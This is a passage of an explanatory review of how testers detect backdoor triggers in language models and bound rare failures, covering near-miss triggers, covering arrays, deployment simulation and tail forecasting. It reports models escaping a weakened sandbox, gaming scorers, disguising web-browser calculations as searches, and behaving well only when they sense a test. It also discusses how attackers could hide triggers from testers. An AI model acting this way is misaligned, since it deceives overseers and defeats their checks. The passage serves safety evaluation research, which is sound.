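| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Government affiliation and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |

Near misses stood out for four of these six backdoors, but not for the two that respond to distress or racism. So testers can't rely on the effect, even when the trigger depends on meaning. The team also included some prompt groups because it expected them to lie near a trigger, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would on arbitrary prompts.

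The government backdoor has a two-part trigger. The model favours redistribution only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Either condition alone leaves its stated views unremarkable. Yet the highest-scoring groups included prompts about the social safety net and prompts claiming a federal post. Each condition therefore has a separate effect inside the model, rather as the parts of a stimulus do under Seitz's rule for animals. A tester who can see those effects may be able to find the conditions one at a time.

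### Unrelated inputs with the same effect

An input can also set off the behaviour without resembling the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents roughly 800 backdoored models for testing methods of recovering triggers. In a post about the work, the team describes models with a trigger that makes them comply with harmful requests. They added 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary to such requests, one at a time. In most models the planted trigger worked well, but so did many tokens that nobody had planted. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of the list of tokens.

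The fine-tuning may have weakened the models' refusals in general, so that many small disturbances can now break them. This explanation is simpler and more plausible than calling all these tokens fuzzy triggers. Most of the models still refused harmful requests when nothing was added, so a low false trigger rate on ordinary requests doesn't show that only one token will work.

The rest of the prompt doesn't have to match the training data closely either. Hughes and colleagues planted triggers using one collection of harmful requests and found that the triggers also worked on three others. Another trigger, trained to make a model label program code as safe, also made it label other material as safe.

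### Shared parts of the model

Different inputs can have the same effect if they act on the same parts of a model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) looks for this overlap by comparing the attention heads that respond to a trigger with those that normally carry the output language. It studies three sizes of Gaperon, which have one Latin trigger for French and another for German.

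To find the trigger heads, they ran the model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger of the same length. They then replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. To find the language heads, they ran the same test on English text with no trigger, replacing a head's output with its average output on French or German text. They kept the ten heads with the largest effect in each test.

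The team measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the sets shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random sets of ten would have an expected index below 0.01. But overlap doesn't prove that the model needs those heads. When the team switched off the shared ones, predictions of German text became much worse, while French was almost unaffected in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models, which trained on a lot of French, have other ways of producing it.

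Kulumba and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lasnier's, found that the sharing does not extend through the whole model. They trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to tell French from English. The classifiers recognised ordinary French at every layer, but in most of the middle and later layers they labelled triggered text as English. Disrupting the trigger's signal at any of those layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still present there. Only the last layer turned it into a preference for French words.

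Together, the two studies suggest that recognising a trigger and producing the response are partly separate processes. The early layers determine how exactly an input must match, while the response may use parts of the model that other inputs can also activate. Both studies examined a harmless change of language in one family of models, so it is unclear whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Hughes and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusal was almost as strong in many backdoored models as in clean ones, so measuring it would be of little help to a tester.

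### Sharpening a trigger

An attacker can make a trigger stricter by training on near misses paired with normal answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. It should take little extra training for a five-token trigger, because the tokens form only 30 incomplete combinations, ignoring order, and the attacker could train on all of them. It is harder to make a topic trigger strict, because nobody can list every prompt that comes close to an obsession with Harry Potter.

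Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoors on about as many near misses as triggered examples. In one test, the Harry Potter backdoor responded to every triggered prompt and to no others. It had often misfired early in training, so its precision came from the later steps. Even then, the topic of Harry Potter had the largest internal difference of all 518 groups. A plausible reason is that the model needs more processing to rule out a near miss.

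The team also tried to hide this internal reaction by penalising the backdoored model for differing from a clean one on near misses. With the weakest penalty, the Harry Potter topic fell from first place to ninth, but the backdoor worked on only 43% of triggered prompts. A stronger penalty that also covered ordinary prompts lowered the topic to 86th place and the backdoor's success rate to 13%. This is encouraging for testers, but the result comes from one backdoor and one way of hiding the reaction.

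### How much a near miss helps a search

The time needed to find the trigger in Khilar's capital-cities model by guessing would depend heavily on how much of the phrase an input had to match. Guessing the whole four-token phrase would take up to 185,000 years at a million attempts per second. If any two neighbouring tokens were enough, there would be about 2.4 billion pairs to try, which would take 40 minutes. If one token were enough, a tester would need only 49,152 attempts. A weak response would require repeated tests, but the search would still be short. If a token worked 5% of the time and the behaviour never occurred otherwise, 59 tries per token would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, for a total of about 2.9 million tests.

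These savings depend on a fragment visibly changing the model's answers. If an attacker has trained that change away, a tester with only black-box access must again guess the whole string. White-box access may still reveal an internal reaction, but mainly when the trigger is close in meaning to prompts that a varied set is likely to include, which an arbitrary string is not. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two models in which a secret string of characters removes the safety training. The prompts that stood out were requests for help with bombs, terrorism and cyberattacks, which pointed to the behaviour someone had tampered with but did not reveal the string.

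## What can a clean safety evaluation rule out?

A safety evaluation is clean if the tester finds no failures. The tester can then calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails, but that limit holds only for inputs like those in the test. A model with a rare trigger fails on inputs that the test probably didn't include.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a prompt distribution, the model answers each one once, and every answer is acceptable. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how high p could be before a clean result became unlikely, and the usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%:

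$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result, which statisticians call the rule of three, is that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, 1,000 clean tests give a 95% confidence upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 3 million failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. Jones and colleagues, who try to forecast failures too rare to appear in an evaluation, give the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use. After 3,000 failed attempts, the jailbreak's success rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 successes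 in a million attempts.

The bound is a worst case, and the best guess is lower. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate from K failures in N tests as (K + ½)/(N + 1). With no failures in 1,000 tests, this gives about 0.05%, a sixth of the bound.

The rule also holds only if the tester notices every failure. In large evaluations, the grader is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. If it detects only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 0.375% after 1,000 clean tests.

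Repeating prompts can weaken the result much more. Suppose the 1,000 tests consist of 100 prompts with ten answers each. If the model is equally likely to fail on any prompt, these count as 1,000 tests. If it fails only on a trigger such as "amber ferry", the repeated answers add no information, so the 1,000 tests count as 100 and the bound is 3%. A tester who doesn't know which case applies can claim only the 3% bound.

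### The bound covers only the tested prompts

The poisoned-recipe experiment shows that a bound for one set of prompts may not hold for another. By the rule of three, GPT-4o's 800 clean answers to the standard questions give an upper bound of about 0.4%, yet the rate with the fishing cue was 8.7%. None of the standard questions mentioned fishing, so the bound did not cover prompts with that cue.

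A bound does carry over to other prompts if the two populations are similar enough. Suppose no prompt is more than k times as common in real use as in the test. With D for the frequency of a prompt and q for its elicitation probability, as before,

$$
\sum_x D_{\text{use}}(x)\, q(x) \;\le\; k \sum_x D_{\text{test}}(x)\, q(x),
$$

so the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. For example, questions about Sunday deliveries might make up one in 10,000 test prompts but one in 100 of the messages that a shop receives. Then k is at least 100, and a bound of 0.3% becomes 30%. If some prompts in real use could never have occurred in the test, no value of k is large enough and the test gives no bound at all.

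For a trigger that is a fixed string, k can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. If a tester adds random five-token strings to 3 million prompts and finds no failures, this shows with 95% confidence that at most one string in a million sets off the behaviour. An attacker needs only one such string, and there could still be as many as 3.4 × 10¹⁶.

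Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, treat the probability of failure as depending on both the model and the prompt distribution. They generated several artificial prompt distributions and estimated how often models respond to each with extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially across distributions. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

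### Covering combinations of features

A tester can also list features of the context and test enough combinations of them. With 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is a weekend or whether the user asks for a refund, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all would take a lot of compute. If a trigger depends on only one or two features, though, the tester needs only a much smaller set of tests, in which every pair of features takes all four combinations of values at least once. Software engineers call such a set a covering array.

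Four tests are enough for three features:

| Test | Weekend | Refund request | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a set of tests varies whether a conversation is long, whether it is about a refund, and whether it takes place at a weekend. The tests can cover every combination of any two of these conditions without any test combining all three. They would then miss a trigger that requires a long conversation about a refund at a weekend.

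For 20 yes-or-no features, eight tests cover every combination of values for every pair. In the first test, all the features are "no". Each feature is then "yes" in four of the other seven tests, with a different group of four for each feature. There are 35 possible groups, which is enough for 20 features. Any two features are both "no" in the first test. They are both "yes" in at least one other, because two groups of four chosen from seven tests must overlap. Since the two groups differ, each feature is also "yes" in some test where the other is "no". With seven tests in total, the same method could handle only 15 features.

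Larger combinations need more tests, but the number remains manageable. If the tester sets each of the 20 features by tossing a coin, 91 tests have at least a 95% chance of including every combination of three features, and 508 tests have at least that chance for every combination of five. These figures assume that the trigger works every time. If it works only 10% of the time, the tester needs 29 answers to a prompt containing the trigger for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

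This method can find some of the triggers described earlier with very few tests. If the 20 features include a government job and a policy question, at least one of the eight tests contains both, which is what the redistribution backdoor requires. The date trigger in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments is even easier to find, since a tester who thought to vary the year would need only one prompt per year.

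The difficulty is thinking of the right features. A list for a recipe assistant might include allergies, children and alcohol, but probably not fishing trips. Nobody would list "Quartz ledger:" or the voice of Judi Dench without already suspecting them. Covering arrays reduce the number of tests needed to cover combinations of known features, but they provide no evidence about a feature missing from the list unless it occurs in the tests by accident.

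### How much current evaluations sample

Published evaluations of leading models in 2026 range from a few dozen scenarios to hundreds of thousands of conversations. At the low end, the startup Gray Swan tested how often models get a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 single runs would be 4%, so if the figure is a simple share of runs, Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times. Repeated runs make the rate for those scenarios more precise but don't test any new ones.

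Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would break out of it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies after its release.

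The table shows the bound each sample could have supported if the tester had found no failures and every item had been drawn independently.

| Evaluation | Sample size | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the scoring, GPT-6.2 Astra | 25 | 11% | 110 million |
| Sandbox escapes, Mythos 5.2 | 1,800 | 0.17% | 1.7 million |
| Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 54,000 | 0.0056% | 56,000 |
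| ChatGPT replies, GPT-5.4 | 700,000 | 0.00043% | 4,300 |

A developer can't add these samples together to get a lower bound, because they contain different kinds of input and test for different failures. The same is true within a single system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on challenging prompts, fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several messages, and hostile instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that even related tests can give different results. In longer conversations, the model did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance.

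Tests that use a single short prompt also miss triggers that depend on the length of the conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests in November 2026 for the broader reason that they may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

### Deployment simulation

OpenAI addresses the mismatch between test prompts and real ones with deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues take conversations with a model already in use and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a language model grades it. The team uses the share of bad replies to forecast the failure rate after release, and can later check that forecast against real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and covered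 20 types of misbehaviour.

The team compared these forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The usual test for extremism was clean for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But in real traffic, the graders found extremist content in 0.1 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 2.0 from GPT-5.1, 0.8 from GPT-5.2 and 4.6 from GPT-5.4. The usual test for non-violent wrongdoing was also clean for GPT-5.4, but the graders found it in 11.4 of every 100,000 real replies. The graders may have flagged some replies wrongly, but the clean tests did not reveal that the rate of extremist content had risen more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

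The simulation predicted that rise, though it put the new rate at 1.3 per 100,000 instead of 4.6. It predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions. The difficult prompts predicted it correctly in 7 of the 13. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

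The method has clear weaknesses even for failures that are common enough to measure. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as in GPT-5.2. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

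Rare failures are a more basic problem. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million; the chance of seeing one is about 10%. Eshra and colleagues describe this as a loss of resolution. For instance, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain no failures about 50% of the time if the failure rate were one in a million, and about 93% of the time if it were one in 10 million. A clean result does little to distinguish these rates, although the higher rate would produce ten times as many failures.

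The bound is looser still if the tester doesn't know what kind of failure to look for. When Williams and colleagues searched the 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for new types of misalignment, they assumed that the search would reliably detect a type only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. They found none, which on these assumptions rules out only new types that occur in more than 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000. This is nearly seven times the bound from the rule of three, which assumes that a single case is enough. The evidence that the search would have detected a new type is limited to a single, fairly common behaviour, the calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

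Even replayed conversations are only a sample of real use. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and programs that use OpenAI's models directly. The age and source of the conversations also matter. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

Replaying old conversations keeps the earlier messages, so unlike testing with single prompts, it can reveal a trigger based on conversation length. But it is unlikely to reveal a planted string, because old conversations are unlikely to contain it. It can also miss date triggers, since old conversations contain old dates unless the tester changes them. Finding planted strings and date triggers requires a directed search.

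### When the trigger is the absence of a test

Some models can detect that an input is probably part of a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test and misbehaves otherwise. If every test prompt contains signs that the model detects, a million prompts will produce no failures. The rule of three then gives a bound of three in a million for prompts that look like tests, but the failure rate in real use could be 100%.

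Collecting more test prompts raises the chance of including an ordinary rare trigger. It doesn't help when the trigger is the absence of signs of testing, because no prompt with those signs can contain it. To test for this kind of trigger, the tester has to remove the signs.

Tests may be hard to disguise because the signs can be obvious. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked it which came from tests. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Its reasoning often mentioned simple formatting clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". This experiment measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model might never consider the question during ordinary work, or might behave the same whether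 or not it thinks it is being tested.

The team therefore also checked the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might check or score its work. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way in more than 60% of alignment test cases, compared with about 0.1% of real conversations. Graders also judged that this reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment.

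Newer models show more signs of evaluation awareness. According to Help Net Security, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. If so, counting expressed suspicions underestimates evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes. These findings weaken the evidence that models behave no worse outside tests, though none of them shows that a model does behave worse.

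Replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious signs that a conversation is a test. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, nearly the same rate as for real ones. A model that misbehaved only when it thought a conversation was real would therefore have the opportunity to misbehave in about 95% of the simulated conversations.

Agents are harder to deceive because they use tools whose results depend on the state of real files and networks. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate those results. They then showed a second model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the program code and records of past tool results, that rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

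### The comparison with driving

Engineers who test automated cars face a similar problem. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers dangers that arise when no part of the car has broken down. In the standard, a "triggering condition" is a feature of a driving situation that sets off a dangerous response, such as low sun that blinds a camera. The standard requires developers to reduce both the dangerous situations they know about and those they don't. They can test the known ones directly, like the features on a tester's list, but have to discover the unknown ones by driving or by searching for them.

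Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse takes

$$
\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}
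$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

A developer can test a language model much faster than a car, since many copies can answer prompts at the same time. Three million tests are feasible, and OpenAI's study used more than a million conversations. Choosing the prompts is a greater obstacle than running enough tests. A mile of test driving is fairly similar to a mile of ordinary driving on the same roads, because a car's exposure to the sun doesn't depend on how good its cameras are. But someone who knows a model's trigger can use it in every prompt.

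In both fields, the evidence also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. New driving software may respond differently to low sun, and fine-tuning can give a model a new trigger. A developer who fine-tunes a model after 3 million clean tests can't assume that the bound of one in a million still holds.

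## Can failures too rare to observe be forecast?

A tester who sees no failures can often learn more from the results than the rule-of-three bound. Some prompts probably came closer to causing a failure than others, and the closest ones provide information about untried prompts. Researchers have developed several methods that can use this information to estimate failure rates far too low to measure by counting. These methods work mostly when a rare failure is a more extreme version of something already in the sample, which is usually not true of a failure caused by a hidden trigger.

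### Measuring how close a prompt comes to failure

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, base their forecasts on elicitation probabilities. A prompt's elicitation probability, q, is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the failure. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time, whereas q can distinguish between prompts that look safe in almost any test. For example, a prompt with a q of 10⁻⁴ is 100,000 times as likely to produce a failure as one with a q of 10⁻⁹.

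The tester can sometimes calculate q, the probability of the harmful answer, without repeated sampling. If the harmful answer is one particular sentence, q is the product of the probabilities the model computes for each of its tokens. This takes a single run of the model, even if q is 10⁻³⁰, but it ignores every other wording of the same harmful information.

The next step is to convert q to an elicitation score,

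$$
\psi = -\ln(-\ln q).
$$

The score rises with q, from about −2.9 at q = 10⁻⁸ to 0.4 at q = 0.5 and 4.6 at q = 0.99. It can take any value, so extending a trend in the scores never produces a probability above 1.

Now let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

$$
\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,
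$$

where a is negative. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, which has a location μ and a spread β. The share of it that lies above a high level x is

$$
1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta},
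$$

because 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. The logarithm of this share is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x. Theory alone doesn't show that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues expect it partly by analogy with the smooth trends in language model training, so the case for the method rests mainly on its test results.

### Extending the line

The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, the tester needs the score ψₙ that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψₙ) = 1/n gives

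$$
-\ln n = a\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.
$$

Jones and colleagues print ln n − b in the last expression, which seems to be a mistake because it doesn't follow from the line before. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, the line is fitted to only these two points, which gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

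| One prompt in | Score ψ | −ln q | Elicitation probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 4.1 | 0.017 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the score by about 0.41, which divides −ln q by 1.5. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not turn up the harmful answer. But the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce it about once in 60 tries.

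### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For four Claude models, they then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with log-normal forecasts, which fit a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

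The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 100 prompts | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

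An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is small compared with the range of the true values, which spanned dozens of orders of magnitude. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000.

Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so the line tends to overestimate.

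These tests used the probability of a specific sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

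The method also worked for misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and varied the system prompt. The method forecast the highest probability of choosing the bad option with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. However, a model may act differently in an open-ended task than when choosing between two options.

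None of these experiments covered more than three orders of magnitude, while a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would have to cover six. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, which is seldom the case for a real developer.

### When the test lacks the dangerous kind of prompt

The most serious objection is that the forecast can underestimate failures caused by triggers. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) shows that the forecast normally tends to overpredict, but can be too low when real use includes a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate and the test doesn't. Prompts that contain a trigger are of this kind.

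Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, which appears to be a fuller version of the same work, divide the error into parts:

$$
\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G.
$$

T is due to chance, and with ten scores it is positive on average. The method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores, but the true rate is lower by a factor of about 1.8 on average (on a logarithmic scale), which makes the forecast rise too steeply. C depends on how the tail of the scores curves and can be positive or negative. G is the amount by which the forecast falls short because the test contained none of the dangerous kind of prompt, and it is never negative.

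G can be far larger than the other two. For example, a variant of model A might always fail when a prompt contains "amber ferry" and have only a tiny chance of failing otherwise. In a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻¹² and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻¹¹. Extending the line to one prompt in ten million gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸. But if one prompt in a million contains the phrase, ten million prompts will include about ten that fail every time. The test of 1,000 prompts had only a 0.1% chance of including one of these.

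Forecasts can also be too low when no trigger has been planted. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time, probably because one model wrote all their prompts on a topic from the same instruction, so the prompts varied much less than those of real users.

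### Training a model to make its failures predictable

No statistical method can forecast a model's response to rare prompts if common prompts carry no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its highest scores follow the line. They repeatedly split a training set at random into a small part that represents testing and a large part that represents deployment. They use the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large part, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast, which they call the forecastability loss.

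A model can reduce forecast error by becoming more dangerous, because a forecast that is too low becomes accurate if test prompts elicit more failures. In one run with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each training signal that would lower a prompt's risk score.

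In one of the two main experiments, a password game, the system prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and told the model never to reveal it, while user prompts tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the user prompts were attacks that a search algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model directly to keep the secret. Both methods made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely.

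In the other experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from simply training the agent to perform well. With each forecast also corrected for the bias seen in training, the factors rose to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

A model can also learn to score better without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 full replies from a 4-billion-parameter model in a version of the game with stricter instructions. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

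On the toxic WildChat prompts, the method at first made the models' replies collapse. A gentler version reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

The remedy requires training to include examples of the rare kind of prompt, as it did in both main experiments. A developer who has never heard of "amber ferry" can't supply them. The method therefore helps against kinds of attack the developer knows about and expects to meet in new forms, but offers little protection against an unknown trigger.

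### Importance sampling

A tester can also use importance sampling, which means deliberately making a rare failure more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for that change. In an invented example, a model fails on half of all prompts that mention a boat and never otherwise, and one ordinary prompt in 1,000 mentions a boat. The failure rate on ordinary prompts is 0.05%, so a test of 100 ordinary prompts would produce no failures about 95% of the time.

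The tester instead uses a set in which half the prompts mention a boat. Out of 100 prompts, about 50 mention one and 25 fail. Boat prompts are 500 times as common in this set as in ordinary traffic, so the tester counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 25/500 divided by 100, or 0.05%, which is correct.

In general, if R(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the altered set and D(x) is its frequency in ordinary traffic,

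$$
\sum_x D(x)\,q(x) = \sum_x R(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{R(x)}\,q(x).
$$

The fraction in the middle is each prompt's weight. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered set can include every prompt that causes failures. If only prompts about boats caused failures, a tester who suspected trains and built a set without any boats would get an estimate of zero, however many prompts the set contained.

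Wu and Hilton used algorithms to choose the altered set. They estimated how often models with one, two or four layers output particular tokens on random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or jumbled Spanish words. Each estimate could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of those tokens even once.

One of their two algorithms finds which tokens at each position push the model towards the output and samples those tokens more often. The other changes an input one token at a time and tends to keep changes that make the output more likely, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations.

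### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that avoid this search by estimating the failure rate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The better of these methods records the activations just before the model's final step, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, as though the two were independent. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones, and the estimate is the share of the artificial records that would make the model output the token.

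Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments. The artificial records did better than fitting a bell curve to the model's outputs, which barely improved on ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in using activations, because in some cases no search can succeed. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output can be estimated as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the bits as random. A trigger that works only when complete presents a similar search problem. But this particular method probably would not detect such a trigger, since it only recombines activations from inputs that don't contain the trigger.

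The comparison also depends on the loss used to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton used r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This gives a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester in practice wouldn't know the true probabilities, and that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs. Their alternative loss stays finite at zero, and the user can set how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

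### Approaching a rare failure in steps

Sequential Monte Carlo divides a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-10,000 failure might require four steps, each with a one-in-ten probability. The tester can measure each step with a modest sample and multiply the results.

Eshra and colleagues use this approach in RARETRAP, a method that needs only black-box access. In one experiment, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes at least 6,000 tokens in response to a random prompt:

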